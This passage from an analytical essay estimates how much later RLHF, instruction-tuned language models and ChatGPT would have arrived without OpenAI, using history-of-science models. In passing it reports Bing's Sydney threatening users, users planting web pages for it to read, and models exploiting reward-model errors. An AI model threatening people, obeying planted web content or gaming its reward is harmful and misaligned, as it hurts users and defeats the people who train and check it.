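The comparison has another weakness as a test of what would have happened without RLHF, because some of the answers that text-davinci-002 imitated were model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. Several commenters argued about whether imitating a model's highest-rated outputs already counts as reinforcement learning. If every good answer gets the top rating, a model that imitates those answers will learn to write a typical good answer, but its training doesn't reward it for doing better. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can keep improving a model as long as the reward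 model can tell good answers from better ones, though the model can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The evidence suggests that a company without RLHF could have built a useful assistant by 2022, though the assistant would have followed unusual requests less reliably.

### The argument over Sydney

A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst replies, so average quality may be the wrong measure. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot, internally named Sydney, for its Bing search engine. It professed love to a New York Times reporter and threatened some other users. The critic returned to the discussion under the retrospective and argued that Sydney's behavior settled the matter. The critic relied on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen in thinking that Microsoft had trained Sydney with supervised methods instead of RLHF, and called the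 result "economically unviable".

If the guess that Sydney was trained without RLHF was right, the chatbot is striking evidence, because it behaved much worse than ChatGPT despite running on a stronger model, which Microsoft confirmed in March was GPT-4. But another commenter blamed poor supervised training. Sydney often repeated itself, which neither text-davinci-002 nor the LaMDA of early 2022 had done, although they lacked RLHF too. Sydney also searched the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. The critic accepted that bad data was a plausible explanation but offered to bet that Sydney would still fail far more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone.

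Microsoft first responded by limiting the length of conversations, which did not test either theory. We think the most reasonable reading is a commenter's guess that RLHF helps modestly with giving good answers and more with avoiding bad ones. This would also explain why the benchmarks show so little. If so, a company as concerned for its reputation as Google would have had a strong reason to adopt RLHF once it seriously wanted to release a chatbot.

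### Learning from comparisons without reinforcement learning

A different substitute appeared in May 2023, when Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which dispenses with both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. The derivation takes the formula for the model that best balances reward against the penalty for drifting, and solves it for the reward:

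$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here ρ is again the original model, π the new one and β the size of the penalty. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It would be very hard to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between their rewards, so it cancels:

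$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\rho(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\rho(B \mid x)}$$

Training adjusts π to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, so the language model in effect serves as its own reward model. If β is 0.5, and the new model is twice as likely as the original to write A and half as likely to write B, then Δ is 0.5 × ln(4), or 0.69, and the predicted probability that people prefer A is two thirds. If people did choose A, training makes A still more likely relative to B.

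Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. Since DPO is simple and runs on ordinary training software, it suited universities and smaller companies, which had found reinforcement learning expensive and unreliable.

DPO was not an independent route to the same result. It starts from the objective that OpenAI used for language models, and its experiments used comparisons that OpenAI had collected for summaries and Anthropic for dialogue. Still, both the penalty and the Bradley-Terry model were older than OpenAI's language work. An academic group could have found the method without OpenAI, but it would have needed a reason to fine-tune a language model on comparisons and funding to collect them.

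### Human preferences in newer models

Human preferences are now only one of several sources of reward. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, a model compares replies according to written principles, and its choices replace human judgments about harm. Christiano recalled that he and his colleagues had discussed a similar idea early on, that with good enough models one could use an AI's predictions of what people would prefer instead of collecting new judgments.

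Other rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described RLHF as a stopgap until conventional reinforcement learning became feasible for language models (The Decoder, *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*). It soon became feasible. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that training with automatically checked rewards alone had raised a model's accuracy on a high-school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that by January 2026 major gains in capability were coming from using more computing power for reinforcement learning.

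Model reports from 2025 show human preferences surviving alongside these newer rewards:

- DeepSeek's R1 used automatic checks for mathematics, programming and logic, then reward models of human preferences for more general requests.
- Alibaba's Qwen3 combined fixed rules, a model that compared answers with a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences.
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 used automatic checks where possible and otherwise compared its own answers against written criteria.
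- Anthropic listed human feedback for Claude 4 alongside constitutional AI and training in particular character traits.

This gives other laboratories a second route to RLHF. Once a company has built the software to train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, replacing the automatic check with a model of human preferences is a fairly small step. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo by reinforcement learning and had an obvious interest in applying it to language models. We therefore find it hard to imagine that today's reasoning models could exist without anyone trying RLHF. But this route might have opened much later, and OpenAI helped open it too by releasing its first reasoning model in September 2024.

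### If it was inevitable, did it matter?

Critics of RLHF research argue that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, OpenAI's early work did little good or harm. Otherwise, they say, OpenAI is responsible for the good but also for making AI more profitable and hastening dangerous systems. Nielsen (2025) complains more broadly in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work, though well intended, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. The critic of the retrospective also noticed that some people who had defended RLHF research as work that might otherwise not happen later excused its side effects by saying it would have happened anyway.

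Christiano replied to another commenter that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters. He argued that, by the dilemma's logic, scaling up language models would have no effect on the arrival of powerful AI either, since somebody would have done it eventually. Nearly all scientific work, he said, only produces a result sooner. He added that if RLHF did cause harm, one still has to weigh that harm against the benefit.

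The logic of this seems right to us. A shorter advance reduces both the benefit and the harm, but not necessarily in proportion, because the effect of gaining a month depends on when it is gained. In 2018 there were few products for RLHF to improve, but researchers could use it to start on harder problems, such as how to judge work that people cannot check unaided. By late 2022 the commercial effect was much larger. Christiano's case is therefore strongest for the early papers and weakest for the public assistant.

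He also said the most compelling objection was that most of the research meant to follow RLHF did not work well on models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected debate, and methods that split up hard questions, to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but thought he had underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. On this argument, researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models, so much of the head start was wasted.

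The harm is also hard to measure. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and that releasing ChatGPT had done so by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT. Christiano also thought that safety-minded people had probably done more harm by helping to train language models than by developing RLHF. These two efforts are hard to separate, because Anthropic's founders have since agreed that they scaled up language models at OpenAI partly to use RLHF on them.

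## How much later would each result have come?

Scientists working separately have often made the same discovery at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace each arrived at evolution by natural selection. If this is normal, most discoveries would have come only slightly later without their discoverer, and the same could be true of a laboratory's results. Research on simultaneous discovery partly supports this, at least for results that many people can see are important. But it doesn't show how long any particular result would have been delayed, so the ranges for OpenAI's four results are our own estimates. They run from no delay for the idea of learning from comparisons to as much as five years for the public assistant.

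### Discoveries made more than once

The American sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples" and discoveries made only once "singletons". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that history records thousands of multiples. To him, this suggested that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. In early 2017, the knowledge and tools for learning from human comparisons existed, but the problem was getting little attention.

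Merton also thought that singletons, rather than multiples, were the exception that needed explaining. The historian of science John Hedley Brooke summarizes Merton's view as that singletons are "merely forestalled multiples", meaning that somebody else would have made the discovery if the first discoverer hadn't got there sooner. This is plausible but hard to test, because a discovery with only one discoverer also counts in its favor. Merton called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", in a passage quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014).

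Lists of famous discoveries made independently by more than one person have a similar weakness. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled about 150 examples in 1922. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists show only that repeat discovery is possible, because nobody counted the discoveries made only once.

### What chance alone would produce

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance could explain how often researchers independently make the same discovery. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. Several men would reach for some of the apples, and no one would reach for others. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later developed such chance models in more detail.

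If a possible discovery has μ independent discoverers on average, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly k people make it:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

With an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, nobody makes 36.8% of the discoveries, one person makes another 36.8%, and two or more people make the remaining 26.4%. The historical record includes only the 63.2% that somebody made, so multiples make up 26.4/63.2, or about 42%, of recorded discoveries.

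| Average number of discoverers | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | More than one person makes it | Multiples as a share of actual discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |

The chance that someone else would have made a discovery OpenAI made depends on the average number of others who would have succeeded without it. If that average is one, there is a 63% chance that at least one would have succeeded. If it is two, the chance is 86%.

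The average is hard to estimate from history, though, because different chance models can fit the recorded multiples equally well but imply different numbers of discoveries that everyone missed.

The Poisson distribution also doesn't fit the data very well. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) studied 12,564 influential papers published between 1900 and 2020. Each had largely displaced an earlier paper, meaning that later researchers tended to cite the new one without the old. Li and colleagues treated papers that displaced the same earlier work as versions of one discovery. A few discoveries had far more versions than the Poisson distribution predicts. The same was true of Merton's 264 historical cases, Simonton's 1,434, and a database of protein structures.

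Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but add that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when they happen. For OpenAI's results, the question is mostly about timing. Because the distribution is uneven, an average over all of science is a poor guide to any single discovery.

### When is it the same discovery?

Critics of the research on multiples object that, on close inspection, some discoveries fit the label much better than others, according to *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026). Li and colleagues, for example, count Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computing machines and Alonzo Church's 1936 paper on a system of logical notation as equivalent because both reformulated a result by Kurt Gödel. The two are mathematically equivalent, but with only Church's version, people might have thought about computers rather differently.

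The objection matters a great deal for the language result, because the definition of "the same discovery" changes the answer by almost four years. If a translation system counts, academics were 16 months ahead of OpenAI. If only a general-purpose language model counts, the next clear case outside OpenAI in the evidence so far is DeepMind's GopherCite, which came 30 months after OpenAI's paper.

Automatic methods don't remove this problem. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) argues that the citation measure Li and colleagues used can hide simultaneous discoveries when one paper cites the other. OpenAI's 2019 language paper, for example, cited the Darmstadt summarizer as concurrent work.

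Structural biology offers a cleaner test, because two teams working out the shape of the same protein are looking for the same answer. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used a database to which scientists submit each structure before publication. The database usually keeps a structure hidden for two to six months. If a second team submits the same structure during that time, it has almost certainly done the work independently.

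Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving only about 5% of all projects. The losing teams had already finished, so without the winners they would have published much the same results within months. Hill and Stein also note that near-identical projects are hard to find in fields with more open-ended questions, which surely include machine learning.

Scientists seem to overestimate how close their rivals are. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey estimated, on average, a 27% chance that a rival would beat them to publication after they had submitted a paper. The true figure was about 3%. If AI researchers do the same, their recollections that somebody else was about to develop RLHF deserve somewhat less weight. The story that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumor about Anthropic would fit this pattern.

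### From the number of rivals to the length of the delay

A simple waiting-time model turns the strength of the competition into a delay. Suppose that, without OpenAI, its rivals would together succeed at a steady rate of λ per year. The probability that none of them has succeeded after t years is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

At a rate of λ a year, the mean delay is 1/λ years and the median is ln(2)/λ. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the mean is two years and the median about 1.4. The mean is longer because some waits are very long. There is a 14% chance that nobody succeeds within four years. The rates of separate groups add up, so two groups with rates of 0.25 a year each give the same delays.

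Clancy makes a similar calculation for science in general. Several studies of academic papers suggest that a project has a 2–3% chance of being overtaken by a rival. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years. For important ideas, which attract more researchers, Clancy considers a rate of 10% a year, which lowers that chance to 12%.

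Even a 10% chance per year implies a mean delay of about ten years. A rate of 0.5 per year is very high by comparison, since it gives rivals a 39% chance of reaching the result in the first year. We think a high rate is reasonable for RLHF because the field was growing fast and several groups already had most of the parts, but this is our judgment about one field rather than a finding from the general research.

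Clancy thinks discoveries are most fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterward, because few people try to make them. RLHF's importance was much less clear in 2017 than after ChatGPT's success, so the rate at which others would have discovered it was probably much lower then.

### Why one rival paper does not settle it

A rival summarizer came out only 16 days before OpenAI's language paper, but a single paper is very weak evidence of how often rivals succeed. If they succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of seeing exactly one rival paper in a given year is 30%. At a rate of 2 a year, it is 27%. These chances are nearly equal, but the mean delay is two years at the lower rate and six months at the higher one.

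One event in a year is compatible, at the 90% confidence level, with any rate from about 0.05 to 4.7 a year, or a mean delay of about 20 years down to two and a half months. The estimate also depends on the period chosen. One paper in 16 days suggests a rate of about 23 a year, while one in two years suggests 0.5.

Merton noted that we usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others were working on the same problem without solving it. He concluded that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified, and that a discovery might not be inevitable if fewer people worked on it.

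Rivals' later work is weak evidence of when they would have reached a result on their own, because they react to the winner. Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race before finishing often broadened or redirected their projects, and sometimes built on the winning team's result. After 2017, anyone interested in human feedback could respond in the same ways to the joint paper by OpenAI and DeepMind.

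Not knowing the rate also makes the expected delay longer. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 a year. The average is still 0.5, but the mean delay rises from 2 years to about 5.6, because the lower rate implies an average wait of ten years. The median rises much less, from 1.4 years to 1.9.

The rate probably would not have stayed constant. Clancy points out that it could rise as surrounding knowledge fills in, or fall as researchers move on to other things. For RLHF it almost certainly would have risen, because language models were improving and companies had increasing reason to make them useful. If the rate were 0.1 a year for two years and 1 a year after that, the median delay would be about two and a half years. The chance of waiting more than five years would be 4%, compared with 8% at a constant rate of 0.5 a year. We therefore give little weight to delays of a decade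 or more, even though a constant low rate would allow them.

### When would others have had the language models?

The largest complication is that the language result and the public assistant both needed large language models, and OpenAI was a leader in building them. Let M be the date when somebody understands the method and wants to use it on language, L the date when a suitable language model becomes available to them, and D the time the project then takes. The result arrives at

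$$T = \max(M, L) + D$$

In reality the method (M) arrived in mid-2017 and the language model (L) in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The paper followed seven months later. If the same team had needed to wait for Google's T5, released in October 2019, and had then taken seven months, it would have finished in May 2020, eight months later than it did. A two-year delay to the 2017 paper would not have changed that date, because the method would still have arrived before T5.

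| Model | Company | Date | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | OpenAI used it for the first language result |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | A public model that could write text |
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | A chatbot that took over a third as much computation to train as GPT-3 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | The starting point for InstructGPT |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Trained by December 2020, published a year later | The starting point for GopherCite |

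Google and DeepMind were capable of building such models. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) found in *Who is leading in AI?* that Google, OpenAI and Meta had together developed a large share of the technical innovations behind large language models. According to Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like GPT-3. But they didn't know how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with size, and this held them back.

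A strong general assistant would probably have had to come from a company rather than a university. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run for GPT-3 cost about $12 million in computing, and that the total including experiments was about $49 million. It found no comparable model that academics had built without a company in the two years after GPT-3.

The publication dates make DeepMind look slower than it was. DeepMind had trained Gopher only seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but held the paper back for about nine months, according to Rethink Priorities. OpenAI had also held back its GPT-3 paper, by about four months, so the real gap between the two models may have been closer to 11 months.

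However, Gopher is not fully independent of OpenAI. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* quotes Geoffrey Irving as saying that people at DeepMind began to scale up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019. They wanted the models for alignment methods that rely on communication, and GPT-3 then gave the effort an "organizational push". Irving does not say he started this work, but its timing and purpose suggest that he had some influence on it. Without him, DeepMind might have lacked an early reason to build Gopher.

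### How far did OpenAI hasten scaling?

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three estimates:

- The average trend in the computation used to train AI systems pointed to June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3. Cottier gave this a weight of 30%, because GPT-3 was one of the most expensive systems and the trend describes average ones.
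- Allowing for the fact that some systems run well ahead of the trend gave July 2020, a delay of 2 months. This had a weight of 50%.
- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought that GPT-3 had pushed others in this direction about a year early. This had a weight of 20%.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. It depends heavily on the weights, since the individual estimates range from 2 to 25 months.

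Cottier also estimates how much GPT-3 affected OpenAI's rivals, which is closer to our question. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up language-model scaling at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Rethink Priorities gives the same figures for how long anyone else would have taken either to build a model like GPT-3 or to find the scaling laws behind it if OpenAI had not published.

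These estimates probably understate the effect of removing OpenAI altogether, because they leave in place its earlier models, which rivals used as examples. Nvidia's Megatron, an 8-billion-parameter language model from September 2019, was closely based on GPT-2, and several other developers later used Megatron's software to train models of GPT-3's size. We assume that models as capable as GPT-2 would have arrived up to a year later, and models as capable as GPT-3 between six months and two years later. If OpenAI's model builders had worked at Google instead, both delays could have been much shorter.

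### Could it have been built sooner?

John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, thinks a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview.

This is more plausible than it sounds. OpenAI's labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, and a model of that size could have been trained in 2019. Rethink Priorities estimates that later findings about how to balance a model's size against its training data would also have cut the cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third. But matching GPT-3.5 in every respect would have been much harder than making a small model follow instructions.

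Nobody had that hindsight at the time. In Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a podcast interview from May 2024, Schulman said that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him that language models would be revolutionary. He redirected his team to them only after GPT-3. If someone inside OpenAI needed that much persuading, researchers elsewhere might have needed at least as much. Doubt about language models could therefore have caused a long delay, even though Schulman's claim shows that a lack of hardware need not have.

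He also told Patel that outsiders could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT if OpenAI had let them fine-tune GPT-3.5. They would have needed either several rounds of training in which people corrected the model's own answers, or reinforcement learning. This suggests the last step was fairly easy for anyone with a strong enough model.

### Our estimates

We intend each range to have about a four-in-five chance of containing the true delay. We judged the ranges from the dates of related work rather than calculating them with the waiting-time model. At a rate of 0.5 a year, that model would give every result the same four-in-five range, from two and a half months to 4.6 years, without using most of what we know about each one.

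For deep reinforcement learning, the shorter range assumes that Christiano and Amodei find another employer and similar collaborators. Without them, DeepMind is the most likely source. Its follow-up with OpenAI took 17 months, starting from a working method, and its robotics group had a related system 27 months after the joint paper. DeepMind might have started immediately, or the robotics group might have needed longer without the joint paper as an example.

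If OpenAI's researchers had worked elsewhere, waited for T5, and then taken 7 to 12 months, the language result would have come 8 to 13 months late. If T5 itself had come six months late, the delay could have reached 19 months. But researchers at Google could have used the company's models before publication, and OpenAI's model builders might have built something like GPT-2 at Google on time, so we put the range slightly lower.

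If we leave the researchers out of the estimate, we can start from Gopher. DeepMind published GopherCite 15 months after it had trained Gopher. If Gopher had come six months later, GopherCite would have appeared on the same schedule in September 2022, three years after OpenAI's first language result. If Gopher had come 18 months later, the gap would have been four years. The lack of OpenAI's papers and of Irving could have delayed DeepMind further. But several groups at Google, Meta and the universities could have produced a similar result first, and one of them might have done so with T5 by late 2020.

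OpenAI took 38 months to get from its first language result to ChatGPT. If others had taken as long, the public assistant would have been delayed by as much as the language result. They might have been faster, because they would have started with better models. But Google and DeepMind were reluctant to release what they had, and even Anthropic did not release its assistant to the public before ChatGPT. We therefore extend both ranges upward.

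| Result | Delay if OpenAI's researchers work elsewhere | Delay if they do not do the work | Dates we rely on | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a goal from comparisons, 2011–2012 | None | None | Papers from Paris, Germany and Oregon by 2012 | None needed, since OpenAI did not exist |
| Deep reinforcement learning, June 2017 | 0 to 12 months | 6 months to 3 years | Deep TAMER, September 2017; joint follow-up, November 2018; DeepMind's robotics paper, September 2019 | Christiano's interest survives a change of employer; otherwise DeepMind starts within about two years |
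| Language models, September 2019 | 3 to 18 months | 1 to 4 years | Translation work, May 2018; T5, October 2019; Gopher, December 2020; GopherCite, March 2022 | Google's models come at most a year late; without OpenAI's researchers, somebody else has to think the experiment worthwhile |
| Public assistant, November 2022 | 6 months to 2.5 years | 1 to 5 years | Anthropic's assistant, April 2022; Sparrow, September 2022 | Models like GPT-3 come up to two years late; some company eventually accepts the risk of a release |

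The delay to the public assistant would be ten months longer if we counted from January 2022, when InstructGPT became OpenAI's default. The delays in each column also overlap, so adding them would count some months twice.

The last row covers only assistants trained by reinforcement learning on people's judgments. A useful chatbot trained to imitate good answers could have come sooner.
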